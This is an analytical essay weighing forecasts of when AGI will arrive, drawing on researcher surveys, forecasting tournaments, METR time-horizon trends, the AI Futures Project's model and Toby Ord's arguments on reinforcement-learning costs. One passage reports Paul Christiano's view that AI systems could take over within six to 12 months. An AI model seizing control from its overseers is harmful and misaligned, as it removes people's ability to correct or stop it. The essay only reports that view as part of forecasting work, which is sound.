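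In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the respondents thought the question through. He could not make sense of the 69 years between HLMI and full automation of labour. He asks whether researchers expect machines that do everything better than people, including AI research, to sit largely unused for generations. He suspects that they were "choosing not to think about this too hard" and assumed that life would go on at a normal pace. If he is right, the 2047 date reflects a general impression of the field rather than a worked-out forecast.

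### The arguments for a long wait

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025 and collected 475 survey responses, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

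Of these respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that more than 60% thought human-like reasoning would also need symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logical statements.

The 76% were answering a question about methods, not dates, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher who thinks current methods will fail may still expect better ones within ten years. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. The panel began its work before OpenAI released o1, and some respondents may have pictured larger chatbots. Those respondents would now regard the later training on checkable problems as a new method, while others would regard it as more scaling, so nobody can say whether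 events have proved the 76% right.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have made the most detailed case for a late date. They co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and both used to work at Epoch AI. In April 2025 they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about 30 years away, though they expect AI to eventually cause explosive economic growth.

They argue that the skills people find impressive, such as chess or competition mathematics, are the easy ones to automate. Abilities that people take for granted, such as handling objects or keeping a long project on course, evolved over a far longer time and are harder to reproduce. In their view, AI gained each major new ability only after developers had multiplied their computing power many times over. Several such abilities are still missing, and companies can afford only a few more tenfold increases in computing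 power before the cost becomes a large share of the economy. They also doubt that a company could escape this limit by using AI for AI research, because research needs experiments, hardware and data as well as ideas.

Superforecasters seem to share the last of these doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose only to 18% if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

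Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a model trained mainly to predict text cannot reach human-level intelligence, because text holds too little information about how the physical world behaves. A small child learns much of this by watching and touching things. LeCun wants systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, retain a memory of past events, and plan by predicting the effects of possible actions. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

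Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly outside the data they learned from, so they make confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations. He thinks that more data and computing power make these mistakes rarer without removing the cause, and that reliable reasoning will need a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods. Most of the AAAI respondents agreed with him on that last point. His predictions about the limits of existing methods have done less well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy", and the forecast came true in little more than a year.

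LeCun and Marcus had both come to expect human-level AI by about 2035, so they are no longer good examples of people who expect AGI in the 2040s or later.

### How forecasts made since 2022 have fared

The largest test of superforecasters on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its questions, on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

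Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than either group had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached it in the summer of 2025 with 35 points out of 42. Bad luck might explain one miss at those odds, but it is a poor explanation for misses in the same direction on several tests.

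A group with very different views did better. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, an online publication, collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the forecasts. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
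|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer screen | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
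| Americans who call computers and technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Several of the starting scores were already out of date when people answered, because o3 had just raised the programming score to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score to 24%. Even so, the respondents, whom most AI researchers would have considered easily excited about AI, made forecasts that were close on two benchmarks, slightly too high on one and too low on two.

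The survey's worst miss was revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that doesn't explain the error, because even tripling the true year-end total of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. The forecasters also weren't worried enough about biological and chemical weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of that risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

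Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison covers 2026 and relies mostly on LEAP's forecasts. Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he scores his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI Digest readers had therefore expected more of AI by the end of 2025 than most LEAP panellists, asked months later, expected by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

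Todd's other comparisons also show forecasters lagging behind events:

- Todd predicted 23% on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI reached 53% a year early.
- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.
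- *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. *AI 2027* was more accurate than almost all of their forecasts, since events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace it described. Yet its writers later underestimated progress too. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the modellers, gave only even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that the speed-up in AI research was "very unexpected", and all of them now expect that milestone in 2027.

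Researchers' earlier forecasts did better. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after about six years and judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". The systematic underestimates mostly concern the years since 2022, when language models began to improve quickly. Todd gives a similar account of his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he did not know whether the faster trend would last, he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

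### The company leaders' record

Company leaders have mostly erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as a hit, a gold medal at the Olympiad. The four misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

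This is a short list, and the site says it picks the loudest claims, so one hit in five doesn't measure how often leaders are right. The verdict on Altman is also rather harsh, since he wrote only that agents might join the workforce. Todd's rule of thumb is more useful. He found that what leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

By the same measure, some cautious forecasts were further off. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, more than four years later. It reached 94% in 13 months, so progress on that benchmark was about four times as fast as he had expected. Most of the panel had expected even less progress than he did.

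Todd's factor may not apply to the leaders' AGI dates, because it comes from forecasts of a few months and no one knows whether delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, about two years ahead. Tripling that wait would give a date of about early 2031 at the latest. Tripling Demis Hassabis's January 2025 estimate of "three to five years" would give up to 15 years, or 2040. If leaders are instead up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, Anthropic's date becomes early 2028 at the latest.

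### Whether short-term errors carry over to AGI dates

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept all of these results without changing their forecast. High benchmark scores may not mean that AGI is much closer, because benchmarks consist of tidy problems with quick, clear feedback. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI research, but Epoch AI points out that real research involves parallel tasks and millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate the work. Epoch AI uses Erdil to illustrate this position. He and Eli Lifland differed by decades on AGI, yet Erdil could expect benchmark scores to rise about as fast as Lifland did, because he thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AGI is near.

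The AI Digest survey gives this reply some support. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the 2025 results slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. The 2025 results therefore gave no reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

Forecasts of small economic effects have also held up. Todd writes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large change in output or employment by now, and there has been none. An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, looked at a Metaculus tournament that paid prizes for accuracy. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Judging forecasters by benchmarks alone might therefore make them seem more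 cautious than they have been overall.

However, correct predictions about jobs and output don't favour late AGI dates over early ones. They only count against forecasters who expected mass unemployment by 2026. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, made the same prediction because he expected most of the economy to carry on normally for a while even if AI advanced quickly.

Revenue and use at work are harder to reconcile with later AGI dates, because they measure whether people find AI useful enough to pay for rather than how it scores on benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks its results largely fit Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. It also admits that revenue is a counterexample, since even forecasters with early AGI dates had expected about half as much. If AI were impressive only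 on tests, sales should have fallen short of forecasts. But a company can sell a lot of programming help without coming close to LEAP's definition, so revenue counts against only part of the argument.

How much a missed forecast should change someone's AGI date depends on why they chose that date. Erdil and Besiroglu base theirs on abilities that current tests barely measure and on limits to computing power, so a high score in mathematics shouldn't change their minds much. The typical survey respondent has more reason to reconsider. A researcher who put a famous mathematical proof in the 2050s and HLMI in the 2040s probably drew both dates from one general sense of how fast AI improves, which appears to have been wrong by almost three decades on the proof.

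Superforecasters did worse than subject experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, so their reputation doesn't settle the matter either. Sarma and colleagues add that the two groups still disagreed about the risks of AI after months of organised debate.

LEAP's panellists have changed their forecasts only a little. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale. Superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups gave their latest forecasts before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in autumn 2026 and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

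## The case for AGI before 2030

People who expect AGI before 2030 argue from trends, and few of them claim to know what the finished system will look like. AI has improved quickly for several years. They think a few more years at the same pace would produce systems that can do most AI research, and that those systems could then develop whatever AGI still requires. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin adds that limits on the supply of chips should slow the industry's growth by about 2030, so AGI could take much longer if it has not arrived by then.

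### Todd's four drivers

Benjamin Todd set out the argument in March 2025, in an article for 80,000 Hours. He named four ways in which companies were improving their models:

- In pretraining, a company trains a larger model on more text, which gives it broader knowledge and makes mistakes at any one step less likely.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable problems turns that model into a reasoning model.
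- More thinking time (inference scaling) improves its answers.
- Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a project in many steps.

Progress in one driver increases the gains from others. A better base model finds more correct solutions during reinforcement learning, which provides more successful examples to train on. A model that reasons more reliably also makes better use of tools and extra thinking time. Todd's central claim was that all four drivers would continue to produce progress through 2028.

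So far they have, Todd found when he reviewed the article in October 2026. He had also projected the existing trend to the end of 2026, and he judges that about three of those projections were on track and three or four were too slow. One cause was that he had treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve that is shallow at the bottom and steep in the middle, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

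His review supports the claim that AI would keep improving quickly, although the period it covers has two years left. It provides less evidence about whether that improvement will lead to AGI.

### Extending the trends

Forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. According to Wiblin, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months since then. Other estimates show a more gradual speedup. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning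 took up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets, but said the pace still suggested AGI in about three years.

Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, and a four-month one by 512.

On this reasoning, AI should be able to do eight-hour tasks well before 2030, the LEAP panel's median forecast. In May 2026 the best model on METR's chart, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching eight hours requires log2(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings. At the four-month rate that takes five to six months, which points to October or November 2026. Even at the old seven-month rate, it would take until only about March 2027.

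The four-month rate comes from the 50% horizon, so this calculation assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar. The available 80% figures also fit. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and Mythos Preview's was nearly three doublings higher nine months later. But these figures cover only two models, and METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

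METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% one, as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now a little over seven hours. This rough estimate is close to what the extrapolation predicted, and the LEAP expert's date looks about three years too late.

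The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do. Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Wiblin says the index has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived, although some other analyses show a smaller acceleration. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI, so the index is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how close AGI is.

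On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview brought roughly six months of progress in three months, and then the rate seemed to return to normal. Wiblin concluded in July that the jump probably happened just because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model earlier than the trend implied. That now looks too cautious, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025.

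### Objections to the time-horizon trend

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where companies train their models hardest. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that calls for judgement. Its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI had similar results when it tested six models on its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two with the highest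 scores on the Capabilities Index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's published results for AI on their internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated his estimates from the Capabilities Index, which may exaggerate the difference. Real work also includes tasks that no AI could finish, for example because it lacks access to a file. If more than one task in five fails for such reasons, the 80% horizon is close to zero however capable the model is. Still, the gap is so large that some of it is probably real.

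Another objection is that METR times skilled people who are new to the project, as a new freelancer would be. Wiblin thinks an employee who already knew the software might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. Measured against that employee, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have a four-hour horizon on those tasks.

A 50% success rate is also too low for an employer who wants to replace staff. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model several times can help with the mixed group if someone can recognise the successful attempt, but not with the tasks it always fails.

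Each of these objections amounts to dividing the horizon by some factor, and given a doubling time, we can convert that factor into a delay. The 99% row below uses the simplified formula for success rates with *b* = 1.

| Stricter standard | Horizon divided by | Doublings needed | Delay at four months each | Delay at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5's ratio) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 10 months | 17 months |
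| A person who knows the project | up to 10 | up to 3.3 | up to 13 months | up to 23 months |
| Real work at OpenAI and Google (Naam) | 33 to 41 | 5.0 to 5.4 | 20 to 21 months | 35 to 38 months |
| Using a computer by looking at its screen | 40 to 100 | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months | 37 to 47 months |
| 99% success instead of 50% | 99 | 6.6 | 27 months | 46 months |

Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore accept every objection in the table and still expect only a few years' delay, but the delays add up. Suppose AI has to be 99% reliable at tasks that take an employee who knows the project a week. That requires about ten more doublings from GPT-6 Astra's level, which would end in early 2030 at four months each, or in 2032 at seven months each. The case for AGI before 2030 depends heavily on the faster rate continuing, unless AI can take over research before it is that reliable.

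The table also assumes that every horizon grows at the same rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they start from different levels, but the assumption may be wrong for messy work. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, and Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is closing.

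The last difficulty is that METR ran out of hard tasks. To measure a model, it needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do several of the hardest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR then warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

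Small samples made this worse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, according to METR (2026). Correcting errors in the human completion times might also lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. These corrections are large for a single measurement, but if horizons double every four months, even a 60% cut sets the trend back by only about five months.

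METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while treating human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

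Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor always represents the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, and above that point difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

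METR's November update added much longer tasks, so the week-long horizon isn't based only on the old set. But the update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### The turn in opinion from December 2025

Tens of thousands of programmers, including Andrej Karpathy, tried Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code in December 2025. By Wiblin's account, they found that they could finally leave an agent alone with a substantial project.

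Wiblin was surprised because he saw no progress on the obstacles people had discussed all year, such as the inability to learn on the job. His explanation is that ordinary scaling had made each step of a task more reliable. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore let people leave an agent to work unsupervised.

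On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The week-long horizon reported in November is around the top of her January range.

Forecasters also had evidence from revenue, not just benchmarks. In the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700%, and Anthropic's reached $47 billion a year in May. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in July than in December, although the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Wiblin thinks the argument that AI is useless is no longer credible. But he also calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal world output in early 2028 if it kept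 growing at its recent pace, so growth had to slow. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year in September. At the pace from May to September, it would multiply by about 2.6 in a year, compared with 85 at the earlier pace.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who was working on AI governance for the American government, wrote in a personal capacity in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He used the term transformative AI, and added that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that it wasn't coming soon, which left people "flying blind". This is a weaker claim than a prediction, because the same trend can be consistent with AGI in two years or in 15 if nobody knows how far it has to continue to reach AGI.

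By November Christiano had moved further. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had spread much of the doubt of 2025, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

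Wiblin's own forecast changed less, by about one year. In July he thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but he saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He also warned that the mood about AI has swung sharply since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to progress in the technology.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project turns these trends into dates with a model of how an AI company improves its own systems. Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The model then works in five steps:

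1. It starts from estimates of how the leading company's computing power and research staff will grow.
2. Effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do, and therefore how much coding the company's people and AI agents do together.
3. Coding, experiments and the ability to choose good ones determine how fast the software improves.
4. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more of the work and speeds up the next round. Since August 2026 the model has also allowed for the time a company needs to retrain its systems before it benefits.
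5. The modellers run this many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of results becomes the forecast.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI come later, so forecasts for AC don't give a date for AGI.

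The hardest input to estimate is how much effective compute an AC needs. The modellers originally derived it from METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They also disagreed about whether the horizon would start to grow faster than exponentially, which could change the forecast enormously. In August they added two other ways to set the input.

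The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model tracks the uplift minus one and assumes it grows roughly exponentially. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives around May 2028.

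The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April survey that AI made them about four times as fast, while a METR study found that it made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the AC arrives around May 2029, and with 1.04 it arrives in spring 2030.

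Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys of how much AI helps its employees, in which the average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after allowing for Mythos Preview's unusual jump. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the modellers reply that exaggeration could explain such fast growth only if it were growing too. Kokotajlo still chose a longer doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

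The other new method uses the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The modellers extend that relationship, allow for slower growth, and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

By April the forecasters had moved their dates earlier, and in August they moved them slightly earlier again. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He found this reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because one person chose the inputs and the same model processed them. The modellers admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Eli Lifland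 had seen the results of the simplified version.

The modellers also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario as another check. They measured progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The comparison has gaps, since the modellers had too little data to score the largest Chinese company's computing power, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario. It also assumes that the scenario is right about the later stages, which have the least evidence.

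The forecasters adjusted the model's output. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, because it might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. A similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model had worked well for him. All the forecasters moved their dates earlier again in November because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

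## Whether scaling can continue at a bearable cost

All of these extrapolations assume that AI companies can keep paying for progress at the recent rate. In late 2025 many people thought they could not, and this was the main technical reason forecasts for AGI moved later. Much of the doubt came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who argued that reinforcement learning and longer thinking, the two methods behind reasoning models, would soon become too expensive to scale up much further. Wiblin called this the best public analysis he knew of.

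### How little each attempt teaches

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) argues against reinforcement learning by comparing how much a model can learn from it and from pretraining with the same amount of computation. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and then sees the right one. Identifying one of the roughly 100,000 tokens GPT-4 used takes about 16 bits of information. But a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that it gains about three bits per token. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by the roughly 10^13 tokens it was trained on, which also gives about three.

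In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model gets at most one bit of information from a whole attempt: whether it succeeded. The first version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and the second wrote about 23,000. Ord guessed that o3 wrote about a million on each of METR's software tasks.

Suppose a company has enough computing power to train on a billion tokens. It could use them in any of these ways:

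| Use of the computation | Attempts | Most the model can learn | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | – | 3 billion bits | – |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 30,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 3 million times |
| The same, when the model already succeeds 99% of the time | 1,000 | 81 bits | 37 million times |

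A thousand bits can store about 125 characters of plain text. Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning is perhaps a millionth as efficient as pretraining comes from the row with a million tokens per attempt. The last row applies the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no result, −*p* log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. A model that nearly always succeeds learns very little from one more success, so training for high reliability is even less efficient than training for new abilities.

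Ord admits that these figures are only upper limits. A program could give partial credit, which would provide more than one bit per attempt. Bits also differ in value, because knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Ord also had to explain why reinforcement learning had worked so well despite being inefficient. His best guess is that it makes a model very good at the tasks it practises without teaching it much else. DeepMind's early game-playing systems were similarly narrow, and one that beat the best people at Go could not play even tic-tac-toe. If he is right, the inefficiency limits how far skills spread beyond checkable tasks more than it limits skill at those tasks.

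### The price of longer thinking

Ord also argued that most of the reasoning models' improvement came from longer thinking. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. At equal length, the reasoning model's answers were only somewhat better. Most of the gain came from its new ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. The extra training added perhaps 1% to the cost of making such a model, but the best results cost 30 times as much per answer, no matter how many answers the company sells.

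In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1 to find out whether more reinforcement learning could replace longer thinking. On a competition mathematics test, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times as much training. This estimate fits OpenAI's later chart for o3, which shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much training.

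Ord then estimated that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came from about 100 times as much pretraining, would take about 1,000 times as much thinking or about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs one. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. But once reinforcement learning also costs 100, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close to it. To increase reinforcement learning another millionfold, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the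 same size, then use five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended.

### What AI costs compared with a person

In January 2026, Wiblin thought some AI agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. If that were typical, companies would have little reason to pay for longer thinking, and the time-horizon trend would soon stop mattering economically.

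Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this against METR's data. For each model, it selected tasks the model had completed that were about as long as its 50% time horizon, then divided the cost of the AI's work by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Wiblin reported in July that this ratio had stayed at around 3% from one generation of models to the next. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more than they had several years earlier, but mainly because people gave them bigger tasks, which also take people longer. Wiblin withdrew much of his January argument.

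The earlier, higher estimates of the hourly cost of AI work came from dividing the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. That budget has to cover the longest tasks the model ever completes, so for GPT-5 the calculation divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours and greatly overstated the hourly cost.

Redwood Research also calculated how fast the horizon would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. Even with a limit of 1/32, it would have doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit. Rising AI costs relative to human costs therefore can't explain the trend.

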